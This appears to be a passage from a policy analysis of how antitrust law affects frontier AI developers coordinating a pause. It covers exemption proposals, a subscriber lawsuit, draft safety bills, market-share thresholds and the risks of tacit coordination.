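Proposals to let AI companies cooperate without breaking antitrust law differ in how much certainty they offer. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explores how American policy could allow joint testing, shared information and pooled resources while preserving competition. Earlier in 2026, senators tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). A company could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether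 the department currently intends to challenge a particular plan.

Most of the competition experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. One recalled that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competitors. Another preferred guidance because agencies can correct it more easily than Congress can amend a law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. Aidan Gomez objected as co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company that would have to follow rules made by its larger competitors.

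Guidance would bind only the agencies that issue it, so state governments and private customers could still sue. Successful private plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If a court found that a pause had cost subscribers $500 million, the developers would owe $1.5 billion.

By September 21, nine days after Amodei's essay and before any agreement had been signed, subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the four companies had illegally coordinated to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The leaders of all four had supported some form of pacing. Meta, whose chief executive had not, was not named in the suit. The claim may well fail, since public support for an idea is weak evidence of a secret agreement, but other executives might conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

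### Letting Congress set the pace

A law would remove most of this uncertainty, because developers could obey it without first agreeing with each other. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills that were under discussion in Congress by early December. All three would create a new regulator that could block dangerous models.

Only the draft SAFE AI Act deals directly with the speed of AI development. It would let a federal AI-testing body limit how fast developers' capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other inputs they use. The body could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. The draft has a Republican sponsor as well as Democratic ones, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the recent pace, the top score on Epoch's index would rise by about 21 points in that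 time.

Under Anthropic's own draft bill, the government would intervene much less often. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. By November 30, Amodei was asking for a mandatory waiting period as well.

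### How a small field changes the legal risk

With fewer developers, an agreement is easier to negotiate and monitor, but it covers more of the market. Regulators often tolerate cooperation among companies whose combined share is small. AI Central describes a submission to the American agencies that recommended a combined market share threshold of 25% for joint research. In Alder's market, the two smallest of the four developers together have 30%, so no agreement between any of them would qualify. In a field of 40 equal developers, ten could cooperate within that threshold, but the other 30 could continue as before.

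The last condition of the European exception creates a similar problem. A pause agreed to by all the leading developers would be the most effective but also the least likely to leave substantial competition in place. If several stayed out, the agreement would be easier to defend in court but would achieve less.

In August, FTC Chairman Ferguson declined to say whether four or five large AI developers were enough for healthy competition. He called their competition "pretty ferocious" and welcomed signs that building a competitive model was getting cheaper, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Someone hoping that a few developers will agree to hold back might see that trend as bad news.

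Even a public statement can be legally risky when there are only two companies. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, which published newspaper coupon inserts, of using an investor call to invite its only rival to stop competing on price, and Valassis settled. An AI executive who announced "we will pause if our competitor does" would have a much better reason, but would be making a similar kind of offer.

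Very small fields have a legal advantage, because companies do not break American law when they watch each other and independently choose the same course. In the price experiments, pairs often held back without talking, while groups of four or more almost never did unless they could talk. If developers behave the same way, competition law would be the greatest obstacle in a field of perhaps four to eight, where an agreement might work but would require them to talk.

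Two developers would still find it hard to pause without contact, because neither can easily see what the other is training. Independent evaluators could publish findings about each company separately, which would let rivals respond without promising each other anything. If a customer later sued, a court would probably ask whether the companies had also discussed their plans in private.
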